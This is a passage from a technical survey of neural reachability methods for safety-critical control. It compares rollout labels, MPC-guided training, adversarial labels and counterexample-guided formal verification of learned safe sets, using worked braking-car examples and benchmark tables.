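Steer2Reach improved most over uniform sampling on the 40-variable system, where uniform sampling had a match of zero with the same number of collocation points. The gain comes mainly from the rollouts. Without the cap at l, Steer2Reach's relative error rose only from 0.10 to 0.15, whereas uniform sampling had an error of 2.8 even with the cap. Steer2Reach also uses no time curriculum. It trained faster than MPC-guided DeepReach on every problem, taking 51 minutes instead of 83 on the 40-variable system.

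The two methods' relative errors on that system differ by a factor of nearly six, but their matches are almost the same. The match depends only on the sign of the learned value, so MPC-guided DeepReach can have large errors at states far from the boundary and still classify them correctly. The difference in relative error matters little for a filter that only checks the sign.

Steer2Reach lost its narrow lead over MPC-guided DeepReach in a second test. Lee and colleagues ran both methods at several learning rates and took the best result for each. On the 40-variable system, Steer2Reach scored 0.968 and MPC-guided DeepReach 0.983. Of the states that the network classified as safe, 2.53% failed in simulation with Steer2Reach and 0.25% with MPC-guided DeepReach. On the quadrotor, MPC-guided DeepReach scored higher, as it had in Park and Tu's test, with 0.998 against 0.950.

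### Unstable rollouts on the racing car

On the racing car, Steer2Reach barely improved on uniform sampling, which had a match of 0.701 with a standard deviation of 0.073. Park and Tu suspect that the simulation is the cause, because the 1/v and 1/v² terms that apply above 0.5 metres per second make it very sensitive to numerical error at low speeds.

A rough calculation with the published parameters suggests that the problem could be large. If the car is not steering, slipping or accelerating, its yaw rate (the rate at which it turns about its vertical axis) decays at about 113/v per second, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 0.5 metres per second the decay rate is about 227 per second, so the turning should stop almost at once. But each rollout step lasts 0.02 seconds and multiplies the yaw rate by 1 − 227 × 0.02, or about −3.5, so the simulated car reverses its direction of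 turn at every step and turns about 3.5 times as fast as before.

By this calculation, the simulation is stable only above about 1.1 metres per second. Only 8% of the starting speeds lie between 0.5 and 1.1, but a car that brakes hard from a higher speed also passes through that range. At 0.5 metres per second, time steps shorter than 9 milliseconds would make the simulation stable.

Bad rollouts harm Steer2Reach because it trains on the states they visit. An unstable simulation can fill part of the batch with states that lie outside the permitted range or that a real car would never reach. MPC-guided DeepReach also simulates the car in steps of 0.02 seconds, but it evaluates the residual at uniformly random points, so a bad rollout only gives it some bad labels. Park and Tu argue that training tolerates bad labels much better than bad training states.

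They tried three ways of keeping the points inside the permitted range, but none restored the method's performance. Points piled up at the limits when they moved stray states back to the nearest limit after the rollout, and also when they enforced the limits at every step. Discarding stray states removed mostly the later parts of rollouts. If 5% of the remaining trajectories left the range at each step, only 8% would still be inside after 50 steps, so the network would have few training points at the later times, which it needs to learn first.

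The diagnosis is still a hypothesis, because Park and Tu varied the step length only on problems with a known solution, and the car problem has none. Shorter steps did not always reduce the error on those problems, but none of them has equations as sensitive as the car's.

### Labels from optimised rollouts

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by simulating possible futures and picking the best. Feng, Qiu and Bansal used it to label training states in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*. To label a state, their method draws 100 random control sequences around a nominal one, simulates them in steps of 0.02 seconds, and scores each by the smallest margin along its trajectory. The best sequence becomes the new nominal one. After ten rounds, the best score becomes the label. The nominal sequence is always among the candidates, so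 the best score never falls between rounds.

Each search produces many labels, because every state the best trajectory passes through before reaching its smallest margin also gets that margin as a label. For a vertical drone, 300 searches produced about 10,000 labels in roughly a second.

Without a disturbance, such a label cannot exceed the true value, apart from simulation error, because the true value is the one the best control sequence achieves. The label can be too low if the search misses that sequence. Suppose the braking car is at p = 0.55 and v = 1, where the true value is +0.05, and the search finds only a sequence that brakes at 80% of full strength. The simulated car travels 0.625 metres before it stops, so the label is −0.075 and the safe state looks unsafe.

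Long searches are more likely to miss the best sequence, so Feng, Qiu and Bansal search over only 0.2 seconds at a time. The network first trains on labels alone for 20,000 iterations, and then on labels and residuals together under a time curriculum. Whenever the curriculum has moved back by 0.2 seconds, the method builds a new set of labels. Each new search covers a short stretch and uses the learned value at the end of it to stand for everything that follows:

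label = min { smallest margin during the search, learned value at its end }.

These labels depend less on the search but inherit errors from the network. If the learned function for the braking car is p − 0.4v², the state p = 0.45, v = 1 has a learned value of +0.05 and a true value of −0.05. After 0.2 seconds of full braking, the car is at p = 0.27 and v = 0.8, where the learned value is +0.014. The label is therefore +0.014, which is closer to the true value but still has the wrong sign. A full rollout would give −0.05. The curriculum is supposed to prevent this error by fitting later times first.

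Refreshing the labels helped in practice. On the vertical drone, the true safe set covers 26.2% of the state space. Without refreshing, the share of the state space that could be verified as safe with a statistical test fell from 24.6% to 20.0%, and the mean squared error rose from 0.009 to 0.229.

During the curriculum, the method continually adjusts the weight on the labels so that labels and residuals contribute gradients of similar size. To test whether both signals were necessary, Feng, Qiu and Bansal also trained networks on each alone. The table gives the percentage of the state space that they could verify, allowing a failure rate of one in a thousand.

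| Problem | Residuals only | Labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Quadrotor | 71.3 | 43.0 | 93.7 |
| Racing car | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |

The networks trained only on labels failed even though they had far more labels than the combined method (about 10 million versus about 10,000 on the drone). The labels-only drone network learned noisy values, and because the controller follows their gradient, its actions were poor. On the racing car, training on residuals alone produced a function equal to the margin l, which would be correct only if the car could stop instantly.

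The combined method also did better than MPC, the search that supplied its labels. At speeds above 6 metres per second, its controller kept the racing car safe from 76.9% of starting states, compared with 69.4% for MPC. The labels' shortcomings therefore did not limit the final controller to MPC's performance.

A difficult problem may still need many labels. On the racing car, the verified share was zero with 150,000 searches, 53% with 210,000 and 76% with 300,000, and more searches did not raise it further. The quadrotor reached 90% with only 5,000 searches, although it has nearly twice as many state variables.

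### Extra weight on false-safe errors

The final phase of MPC-guided DeepReach lasts 10,000 iterations and gives extra weight, equal to 100 times the learned value, to states with a positive learned value and a negative label. These states appear to be false-safe, but some are safe and have labels that are too low. For example, if the network correctly gives the braking car a value of 0.05 at p = 0.55 and v = 1, this phase multiplies the penalty for disagreeing with the mistaken label of −0.075 by five. The phase can therefore shrink the learned safe set if the search is poor.

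Feng, Qiu and Bansal reduce this risk by starting the search from the actions of the learned controller, which is usually good by this stage. They left the phase out of the two single-signal baselines because it made those networks overfit and perform worse.

### Labels for games

When there is a disturbance, a label has to reflect the worst case. Searching over control and disturbance sequences together is difficult because the best choice for each depends on the other. MADR (MPC-guided Adversarial DeepReach) avoids this joint search by building two sets of labels.

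For the control labels, Teoh and colleagues search over control sequences while the disturbance follows the gradient of the current learned value function in the direction that lowers the value fastest. The label is the best outcome for the controller. For the disturbance labels, the controller follows the gradient instead, while they search for the most damaging disturbance and use the worst outcome they find as the label.

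If the searches were perfect, a control label would be at or above the true value, because the controller has made the best of an opponent that may play badly. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, a disturbance label would be at or below it. Suppose the true value is 0 and the labels are +0.05 and −0.03. The loss uses absolute errors, so with equal weights every learned value between the two labels gives the same label loss, and the residual determines which of these values the network learns. The gap between the labels should narrow as the learned policies improve. Real searches are imperfect, so neither kind of label is a guaranteed bound.

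The adversary is only as good as the network's gradient, which is meaningless at the start of training. MADR therefore skips the initial phase of training on labels alone and collects its first set after the curriculum has run for a while. It also evaluates the gradient at the earliest time the curriculum has reached, because the network has not yet learned earlier times.

In their pursuit game between two wheeled robots, Teoh and colleagues also compared the learned sets with the grid solution.

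| Method | Unsafe share (%) | Overlap with the true safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Grid solution | 7.51 | 1 |
| MADR | 7.82 | 0.997 |
| DeepReach | 4.60 | 0.969 |
| ISAACS | 0.37 | 0.928 |

The methods differ greatly on the unsafe states, although their overlaps are close because most states are safe. DeepReach classifies only 4.60% of states as unsafe, so at least 2.91% of all states are false-safe, which is more than a third of the truly unsafe states. ISAACS misses at least 95% of the truly unsafe states. MADR's unsafe set is slightly too large, and its overlap is high enough that almost no states can be false-safe.

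MADR kept a quadrotor with 13 state variables from hitting a pillar in simulated wind in 98.9% of 100,000 trajectories, compared with 86.6% for ISAACS. In a two-drone game with 20 state variables, no pursuer caught the MADR evader in more than 7 of 100 runs, compared with a maximum of 11 for the DeepReach evader and 29 for an evader controlled directly by MPC. The network again did better than the kind of search used to label its training data.

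In Teoh and colleagues' results, the full MADR method improves on DeepReach. They did not test it with either of its two sets of labels alone, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the searched disturbances.

### Retraining on the outcomes of a fixed controller

Lin and Bansal use labels for a more limited purpose, after the solver has finished. In their verification method, a few failing states with high learned values can raise the threshold and exclude a large safe region. Their outlier-adjusted retraining lowers the values of those states so that the threshold does not have to rise as far.

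They simulate the learned controller from many states and record the smallest margin J(x) along each trajectory. Then they retrain a copy of the value network to predict J(x), minimising

mean of w · (learned value − J(x))²,

where w is 1 if the learned value is too high and 0.001 if it is too low. With these weights, one failing state counts for as much as a thousand safe ones. Suppose the network cannot distinguish two equally common groups of neighbouring states, with outcomes of +0.1 and −0.1. Equal weights would give them all a value of 0, but these weights give −0.0998. The network sacrifices safe states it cannot separate from failing ones, and in return the threshold can fall everywhere else.

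To avoid overfitting, Lin and Bansal kept the version of the network that gave the lowest value to the worst failure in a separate validation set. They then measured how much of the state space they could verify at a failure rate below one in 10,000.

| Problem | Before retraining (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three cars avoiding one another | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| Rocket landing | 33.4 | 36.6 |
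| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 0 | 19 |

The gain is largest where the original solution was worst. In the last problem, the rocket must reach its landing zone without entering forbidden airspace, and no threshold on the original values gave a set that passed the test. The original controller could still land the rocket safely from at least about a fifth of the states, but the learned values did not show which ones.

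Retraining does not change this controller, which still follows the gradient of the original network. The retrained copy only marks where the controller can be trusted. The labels are therefore unbiased for predicting what this controller will do, even if a better one could save more states. Engineers who derived a new controller from the retrained network would have to repeat the simulations, because the old outcomes would not describe the new controller.

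### What labels and residuals can correct

When the aim is to learn the true value function, a rollout label corrects the value at a state directly, wherever the error originated. For example, the braking-car function was 0.025 too high at high speeds but had no residual there. A full rollout from p = 0.49 and v = 1 under full braking gives a label of −0.01, which reveals the error at once. With residuals, the correction has to start at low speeds and spread to higher ones.

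A label contains the mistakes of the policy that produced it, but a residual does not depend on how well any policy performs. The residual compares the learned function with the equation, which the true value function satisfies wherever it is smooth. However, the absolute residual treats errors in both directions alike, and Givens and colleagues note that this allows the network to classify unsafe states as safe. Labels make it easy to penalise false-safe errors more heavily, as both retraining schemes do.

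New labels can remove some of the bias in the old ones. If every label for the braking car came from a controller that braked at 80%, the network would learn p − 0.625v². A controller following the gradient of this function would brake fully, so the next set of rollouts would produce the correct values. This works because the first controller was wrong only about how hard to brake. If a controller always turned left around an obstacle when only a right turn was safe, the labels might contain no evidence of the safe route.

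Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, warn that this bias can compound, because a poor policy produces biased values, which then produce a worse policy. They tested MPC-guided DeepReach on two harder problems and could not verify any part of its learned safe set on either. In one, where a quadrotor with strong thrust had to fly through a gate, the sampling search succeeded from only 0.3% of random states, while their own controller succeeded from 4.8%. Labels from the search would therefore wrongly mark as unsafe more than nine in ten of the states from which their controller succeeded.

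Feng, Sahin and colleagues combine long rollouts with a discrete-time counterpart of the residual. Half of their training targets come from rollouts of the learned policies. The other half are computed one step ahead, by trying each control and disturbance at its upper and lower limits and using the learned value of the resulting state. These one-step targets avoid the errors of a long rollout but depend on the accuracy of that learned value. With this mixture, they verified 3.65% of the state space for the gate problem, close to the 4.8% from which their controller succeeded. Probably no controller could succeed from most of the remaining states. Their method also differs from MPC-guided DeepReach in its networks, its time windows and how it chooses actions, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of mixing targets.

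On its larger systems, *Contract2Reach* trains on the lower of two targets, one from a rollout and one computed from nearby learned values. Lee and colleagues point out that the rollout target cannot exceed the true value if the learned value at the end of the rollout is accurate. Taking the lower target reduces false-safe errors, but it also keeps any rollout target that is too low because the controller chose poor actions.

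On the 40-variable system, a badly chosen learning rate made the method miss more of the safe set but did not make it less safe. The best learning rate gave a match of 0.963, and 3.04% of the states that the network classified as safe failed in simulation. Averaged over all the learning rates tested, the match was lower, at 0.922, but only 1.46% of the states classified as safe failed.

Strictly, a lower bound justifies raising a learned value to the bound but never lowering it. Without a disturbance, labels can therefore prove that a state is false-unsafe, but they give only evidence that a state is false-safe, which is the error these methods are mainly meant to remove.

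## Retraining until a verifier finds no counterexample

The methods described so far check only finitely many states, so the network can still be wrong between them. A verifier covers all states at once, and either finds a counterexample or proves that there is none. Several refinement loops retrain the network on the verifier's counterexamples and stop only when a proof succeeds.

The general scheme is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A learner fits a candidate function to a finite set of training states, and a verifier checks whether the function satisfies a stated condition everywhere. If the check fails, the counterexample is added to the training set and the learner fits the function again. The guarantee comes only from the verifier, so the learner does not need to be reliable.

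The braking car gives a small example. The learner chooses a and b in the function W = p − av² − bv, and the condition is that no state leaves the learned safe set during a tenth of a second of full braking. At speeds above 0.1, this step changes W by

0.2(a − 0.5)(v − 0.05) + 0.1b.

The learner starts with a = 0.4 and b = 0. The verifier returns the state p = 0.41, v = 1, where the value falls from 0.01 to −0.009. To fix this one state, the learner could choose a = 0.6 and b = −0.1, which makes the value rise by 0.009 there. The verifier then returns p = 0.026, v = 0.3, where the value falls from 0.002 to −0.003. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the change is zero at every speed, so no counterexample exists and the loop ends. The proof here takes one line of algebra, but the proof for a neural network requires a solver.

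*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) traces the scheme to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who introduced it in 2006 to complete partly written programs. Control researchers later used it to find Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system is stable because they decrease along every trajectory towards an equilibrium. By 2019 they were representing these functions as neural networks. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) did the same for barrier certificates, functions whose sign separates a system's starting states from its unsafe states. Its loop was up to a hundred times faster than existing methods, one of which ran the verifier only after a long training run and, if the check failed, started training again on the same data.

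### Proving a bound on the residual

CARe, the method of Solanki and colleagues, applies the loop to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation itself. The verifier is an SMT solver (short for satisfiability modulo theories), a program that decides whether a logical formula about real numbers has a solution. The formula describes an error. It asks for a state x where

|W(x, T) − l(x)| > ε₁,

or a state x and time t where

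|∂W/∂t + min{0, H(x, ∇W)}| > ε₂.

If the formula has no solution, both bounds hold at every state and time in the domain, so the learned value is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true value. Adding this amount to the learned value, or subtracting it, gives a set that is guaranteed to contain the true safe set or to lie inside it. Solanki and colleagues split the formula into several queries that run in parallel, and the first query to find a solution stops the others.

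No algorithm can decide every formula that combines nonlinear arithmetic with functions such as sines. The solver, dReal, handles this by allowing a small tolerance. When it reports no solution, none exists, but a solution it reports may be a point that comes within the tolerance of violating the bound without actually violating it. Such a false alarm leads to some extra training but cannot produce a false proof.

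Because the error bound depends on the largest residual, the training loss is

mean residual loss + λ · largest residual loss in the batch,

with λ at 0.1 during the time curriculum and 0.3 during fine-tuning. In a batch of 10,000 points, a λ of 0.3 gives the worst point the weight of about 3,000 others. The batch maximum also controls the schedule. The curriculum moves to earlier times only when the maximum is below ε₂, and fine-tuning continues until the maximum has stayed below 95% of ε₂ for about 1,000 iterations. After a counterexample, fine-tuning resumes with 10% of the samples drawn near it.

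Solanki and colleagues report results for one system, a point, described by its position and velocity, that a controller can accelerate. The task is to find the states it can reach within one second from an initial disc, which leads to the same kind of equation. The network has a layer that supplies squares of the inputs, followed by a single hidden layer of 16 sine units. Whenever a proof succeeded, the researchers tightened the target by 10%.

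| Round | Target error bound | Training (s) | Verification (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 837 | 1,367 | Proved |
| 2 | 0.270 | – | 22 | Counterexample |
| 3 | 0.270 | 181 | 2,735 | Proved |
| 4 | 0.243 | – | 5,537 | Proved |
| 5 | 0.219 | – | 237 | Counterexample |

Verification took almost ten times as long as the recorded training. Finding a counterexample took at most four minutes, because the solver can stop at the first one. The proofs took between 23 and 92 minutes. Each proof took twice as long as the one before, although three proofs from one run are too few to establish a trend.

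After the last counterexample, fine-tuning could not bring the loss below the new target, so 0.243 is the best proven bound. This bound is loose for the problem. The margin function, x₁² + x₂² − 0.5, makes the initial set a disc of radius 0.71, which an error of 0.243 would enlarge to 0.86. (The caption of the paper's plot gives the initial radius as 0.25, which would more than double with the same error.) A larger network could probably fit the equation better, but it would also make the solver's formula longer and the proof slower.

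The batch maximum predicted the verifier's result well. In rounds 1 and 3, training had reached its target and the proof succeeded on the first attempt. The verifier found both counterexamples when the target was tightened without retraining. With only two state variables and time, a random batch covers the domain densely, so this agreement may not hold in higher dimensions.

### Checking only the dangerous side

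CARe bounds errors in both directions, but a safety guarantee requires only a bound on how far the learned value exceeds the true value. Givens and colleagues prove that if the learned value never exceeds the margin l, equals l at time T, and has no residual below −δ, it exceeds the true value by at most δ times the remaining time. Raising the safety threshold from 0 to δT then removes every false-safe state. Large positive residuals do not affect this guarantee, but they can make the learned safe set smaller than necessary.

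Givens and colleagues use a network that computes its value by subtracting the product of the remaining time and a positive number from l. This guarantees the first two conditions for any weights, so a verifier would only need to check one inequality. They do not run such a verifier, and they point out that a finite number of samples can give only a probabilistic estimate of δ, so the corrected set does not come with a proof.

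*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) derives related results for Lyapunov equations and for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations, which have a controller but no opponent. A verified bound on the residual gives certified upper and lower bounds on the optimal value and limits how much worse the learned controller can be than the best one. A one-sided bound on the residual is enough to show that the learned function is a valid Lyapunov function, even if its values are inaccurate.

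### Proving that the learned set is safe

Yang and colleagues consider it almost impossible to prove that a network satisfies the equation exactly, so they instead prove the two properties introduced earlier: the learned safe set contains no failure states, and the system cannot leave it in one step. They assume discrete time, no disturbance, and a controller fixed in advance. The result is a safe set for that controller, and a better controller might have a larger safe set.

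Pre-training comes first and takes 100,000 iterations. The true value under a fixed controller satisfies V(x) = min{l(x), V(F(x))}, where F(x) is again the next state. Training a network directly on this equation often fails to converge, so Yang and colleagues use a discounted version,

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), V(F(x))}, with γ = 0.9.

Repeatedly applying the right-hand side of this version converges from any starting function. But this version gives extra weight to the present margin, which makes some unsafe states look safe. Suppose a car's margins over four steps are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and it then stays where it is. Working backwards from the last step, the discounted values are −0.1, −0.08, −0.042 and +0.012. The first state gets a positive value although the car hits the wall three steps later. Even perfect pre-training would therefore leave false-safe states for the later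 stages to remove.

The second stage searches for counterexamples in batches, using the boundary-guided gradient search described earlier, and trains on what it finds. If W is the learned value, the two losses are

failure loss = mean of W(x) over failure states inside the learned safe set,

exit loss = mean of W(x) − W(F(x)) over one-step exits.

Reducing the first loss pushes the values of failure states below zero. Training can reduce the second loss either by lowering the value at x until x leaves the set or by raising the value at the next state until that state joins it. For the braking car's exit at p = 0.41 and v = 1, this loss is 0.01 + 0.009 = 0.019. It depends only on the difference between the two values, so both values can also fall together. Yang and colleagues suspect that this causes much of the shrinkage they observe, and they add a third loss term to counteract it.

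The verifier runs only after the batched search finds no counterexamples, because a pre-trained network usually has many and each verifier run returns just one. If the verifier finds a counterexample, that state is added to the training data and the batched search resumes.

### How the mixed-integer verifier works

The verifier relies on the networks being piecewise linear. Their hidden units are ReLUs, which output z = max(0, a) for an input a. Suppose a is known to lie between L and U, with L below zero and U above. A ReLU is then equivalent to four linear inequalities and a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

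z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ a − L(1 − s), z ≤ U s.

The inequalities force z to equal a if s = 1 and to be zero if s = 0. Writing out every unit this way turns the search for a counterexample into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. To find exits, the solver looks for a state x with W(x) ≥ 0 and W(F(x)) ≤ 0. If it proves that the constraints have no solution, there are no exits.

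The second inequality should be strict, but such solvers cannot handle strict inequalities. As a result, the verifier also rejects a boundary state whose trajectory stays on the boundary. The true value function of the braking car has such states all along its boundary, because the value stays constant under full braking. A network that learned this function perfectly would fail the test, and the loop would have to make the safe set slightly smaller before the proof could succeed.

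In the worst case, the solver has to check every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The value network and the network that models nonlinear dynamics each have two hidden layers of 32 units. An exit query can involve 192 ReLUs, because computing W(F(x)) uses the dynamics network and then the value network a second time. Bounds on the ReLUs' inputs determine in advance whether many of them are active or inactive, but the number of remaining combinations can still be very large.

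Yang and colleagues reduce the number of linear pieces in the networks by a factor of four to five during pre-training. They shift each training state slightly and penalise the network if a unit is active at one of the two states but not the other. The final proof for Unicycle, a task in which a wheeled vehicle avoids an obstacle, then took 12 seconds instead of 43 minutes. For Quadrotor it took 3 seconds, whereas without the penalty the loop exceeded its two-hour limit. Plain weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, gave faster proofs than the penalty on three of the nine tasks but took 141 seconds on Quadrotor.

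### Results on nine tasks

The loop produced a verified safe set for all nine tasks in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The training times below include verifier runs that found a counterexample. The last column gives the share of truly safe states that the final set contains.

| Task | State variables | Verifier runs | Training (s) | Final proof (s) | Safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 1 | 29 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
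| Pendulum | 2 | 1 | 31 | 3.9 | 0.96 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 1 | 175 | 11.6 | 0.91 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 4 | 185 | 1.4 | 0.75 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | 1 | 55 | 2.9 | 0.91 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | 1 | 83 | 171.5 | 0.40 |
| Point Mass | 4 | 4 | 322 | 48.2 | 0.59 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | 2 | 334 | 311.9 | 0.87 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 15 | 854 | 5.5 | 0.40 |

The last column matters as much as the proof because an empty set, which contains no failure states and no exits, would pass verification. On Robot Arm and Cart Pole, the verified set omits about 60% of the states that the controller can keep safe.

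The time for the final proof depends more on the dynamics than on the number of variables. Robot Arm has the most variables, but its dynamics are linear, so the solver does not have to handle a dynamics network, and the proof took under six seconds. Cart Pole has two fewer variables, but its dynamics are nonlinear, and its proof took almost three minutes.

For Robot Dog, Yang and colleagues compared their verified network with an unverified value network that another group had trained for the same walking robot and used as a safety filter on the real machine. They found a starting state that the unverified network classified as safe but from which the robot broke the safety constraint. The verified network classified every state along that trajectory as unsafe. Its safe set was not much smaller overall, because it also included safe states that the older network had left out.

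### What an empty search misses

Across the nine tasks, the verifier ran 30 times, and in 21 of those runs it found a counterexample that the gradient search had missed. Robot Arm accounts for 14 of the 21, and each task contributes exactly one proof because the loop stops at the first. Even so, the gradient search's failure to find a counterexample was poor evidence that the network was correct.

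The 3/q rule explains part of the gap. However many searches find no counterexample, they only put an upper bound on how common counterexamples are. A proof must rule them out everywhere, including in regions that the search never reaches from any starting point.

On Robot Arm, the search found many counterexamples during the first 10,000 iterations, and the share of safe states that were kept fell quickly. After that, the search found almost none, the verifier supplied most of the new counterexamples, and the share barely changed. The remaining errors were probably small, and a statistical test like Lin and Bansal's might well have accepted the network at this stage.

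Errors that occupy little volume can still matter, because a system under a safety filter can spend much of its time near the boundary, where the exits occur. A region of error that random sampling would hit once in a million tries could lie on a path the system takes every day. However, an exit does not prove that a state is unsafe, so some of the late counterexamples may have been harmless.

Clement and colleagues object to the gap mainly because it wastes time. When the search misses the remaining violations, the verifier has to run, which may take a long time, and the one counterexample it returns leads to another round of training. They use the decision-tree search described earlier to make such runs rarer. When the trees' regions yield too few counterexamples, the method samples near those it found earlier. The mixed-integer verifier has to find any violation the search still misses.

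### A proof about a model

The networks in these proofs are very small. The network CARe verified has 16 hidden units and Yang and colleagues' value network has 64, while DeepReach's has 1,536. DeepReach also uses sine units, which the mixed-integer encoding cannot represent exactly. An SMT solver such as dReal can handle sine units, but Solanki and colleagues say that using one limits the size of the network in practice.

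The proofs also apply to a model of the system. For tasks with nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues train a network on simulated steps and verify the safe set for that network. They do the same for nonlinear safety constraints, so on tasks such as Point Mass the verifier works with an approximation of the obstacle. They treat the approximate system as the one to be made safe, which is reasonable for a benchmark, but acknowledge that real applications would have to account for how it differs from the true system.

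A small modelling error can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the verified function for the braking car is p − 0.5v², but the real brakes deliver only 90% of the modelled force. The car then needs 0.556v² metres to stop. At p = 0.52 and v = 1, it is inside the verified set but hits the wall because it is 3.6 centimetres short of the distance it needs to stop.

Clement and colleagues prove that a filter built on the verified function keeps the system safe if the learned dynamics match the real dynamics under the backup controller everywhere in the safe set. They also tested the filter on a small real racing car, on a previously unseen track, and recorded no safety violations. This suggests that the mismatch between the learned and real dynamics was tolerable in that test, but the proof doesn't cover such a mismatch.

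As one remedy, Givens and colleagues leave slack by training for a residual of at least +ε instead of zero, which deliberately makes the learned value too low. They prove that if the residual is at least +ε everywhere under the model, the learned value stays at or below the true one for any real system whose Hamiltonian differs from the model's by at most ε at the learned gradient. For the car with weak brakes, p − 0.556v² has just enough slack at each speed. In their tests on the aircraft pursuit games, the tolerated mismatch grew with ε, and the loss of accuracy grew in proportion.

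### Faster proofs

A verifier for continuous time can save work by checking only the boundary. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this for control barrier functions with ReLU units. Its verifier moves along the boundary from one linear piece of the network to the next. On each piece it first applies a simple test that is sufficient for safety, and solves the exact nonlinear problem only if that test fails. It also checks where pieces meet, because a control that works on one side may not work on the other.

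Zhang and colleagues also train the network to have fewer pieces along the boundary. Their penalty is similar to Yang and colleagues' but applies only to states near the boundary. They group these states into clusters and penalise differences only within each cluster, so that distant parts of the boundary can keep different shapes. As in the other loops, they add the verifier's counterexamples to the training data.

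Bound propagation takes a whole box of inputs and computes a range that is certain to contain every output, so it doesn't need to search for individual states. *TorchLean* (2026) uses it to bound the residual of a differential equation in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. It computes ranges for the network's value and derivatives over a region, then combines them by interval arithmetic into a range for the residual. If that range lies between −ε and ε, so does the residual at every point in the region. The worked example is a fluid dynamics equation in one space dimension.

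The computed ranges can be much too wide. For the braking car's function p − 0.4v², the residual is −v + 0.8v. If v can be anywhere from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the first term a range from −1 to 0 and the second a range from 0 to 0.8, so their sum appears to range from −1 to 0.8. The true range is −0.2 to 0, because both terms contain the same v and add up to −0.2v. Splitting the speeds into ten intervals makes the computed range much narrower. The top interval, from 0.9 to 1, gives a range from −0.28 to −0.1, and no other interval goes lower. But with six variables, splitting each into ten intervals produces a million boxes.

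### Building the proof into training

Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use bound propagation to remove the separate verifier. Their network B should be positive or zero on the starting states, negative on the unsafe states, and increasing along trajectories wherever B = 0. At each training step they compute guaranteed bounds for whole sets of states and add up three losses:

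- max{0, upper bound of B on the unsafe states + ε}
- max{0, −lower bound of B on the starting states}
- the sum, over small sets that together cover the boundary, of max{0, ε − lower bound of the rate of change of B}

Each loss is zero only if its condition holds at every state in the set, so a total loss of zero proves that B is a valid certificate. The method finds the sets that cover the boundary by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding parts where B provably has no zero. It must repeat this at every training step because the boundary moves. If the bounds are too wide, the loss may stay positive even for a valid certificate, which pushes training towards functions whose bounds are easy to compute.

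Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run succeeded, with average times between half a second and 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the counterexample loop, was slower on nine of the systems. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 48 seconds on average and succeeded in 80% of runs, while set-based training took one second. FOSSIL was faster on the other four systems, once by a factor of 190, so their claim that it is consistently slower is too strong.

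The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. On a linear system with four variables, a single-layer linear network succeeded in every run, but deeper networks succeeded in 30% to 90% of runs, depending on the settings. On a system with exponential terms, the single-layer network never succeeded, and the best deeper network in the same comparison succeeded in 90% of runs.

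These problems are easier than reachability in two ways. First, the systems have no control input or disturbance, so there is no maximum or minimum to bound. Second, a barrier certificate only has to separate the given starting states from the unsafe ones, so a simple function whose boundary is far from that of the true safe set may be enough. A single linear layer, which can only represent a flat boundary, worked for the four-variable system, but it would exclude many safe states if the aim were to find as many as possible.

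## When a refinement loop is guaranteed to stop

A loop that retrains on every counterexample may never run out of them. Even if a loop stops, its network may not be valid, meaning that it satisfies the stated condition everywhere, or close to the true value function. A loop that quits after 1,000 rounds always stops, but its network may be useless. Yang and colleagues' loop returns only proven networks, but it can reach its iteration limit before it finds one, and a proven safe set can omit most of the truly safe states. If CARe's loop reaches a proof, the proof also limits the network's distance from the true value function.

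Hofgard's convergence theorem shows that the learned value function approaches the true one if the largest residual goes to zero. Because the theorem assumes the residual shrinks, it holds for any training algorithm. A second theorem shows that some network makes the largest residual as small as desired, provided the true value function's gradient does not change too abruptly. Neither theorem gives a reason to expect that a particular loop will make the residual that small.

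### A loop that never stops

In the braking car example, a loop can correct every counterexample and still run forever. The learned function is p − av². Training adjusts only a, whose correct value is 0.5. A counterexample is a one-step exit, and each step is a tenth of a second of full braking.

Training starts from a = 0.4. At 1 metre per second, the exits lie at distances between 0.4 and 0.419 metres. Suppose the verifier always returns the middle of this range, and training makes the smallest change to a that fixes the returned state. The first counterexample is at 0.4095 metres, so training raises a to 0.4095, which puts that state just outside the learned safe set. The next counterexample is at 0.418 metres. Each round closes 9.5% of the remaining gap between a and 0.5, so after 100 rounds a is 0.499995 and the verifier still finds exits.

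*Inductive Certificate Synthesis for Control Design* (Ravanbakhsh, 2018) notes that a refinement loop ends when it finds a solution or rules out every candidate, and that with continuous states it may never do either. With finitely many states, the loop must end because each round adds a state that was not already in the training set.

Requiring a margin fixes this. Suppose training must push the value at each stored counterexample down to −0.01 or below, or else raise the value at the next state to at least 0.01. Then a rises by at least 0.01 per round, and the loop stops at a = 0.503 after seven counterexamples. The margin makes the safe set slightly smaller. At 1 metre per second, the set begins 3 millimetres further from the wall than necessary.

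### The packing argument

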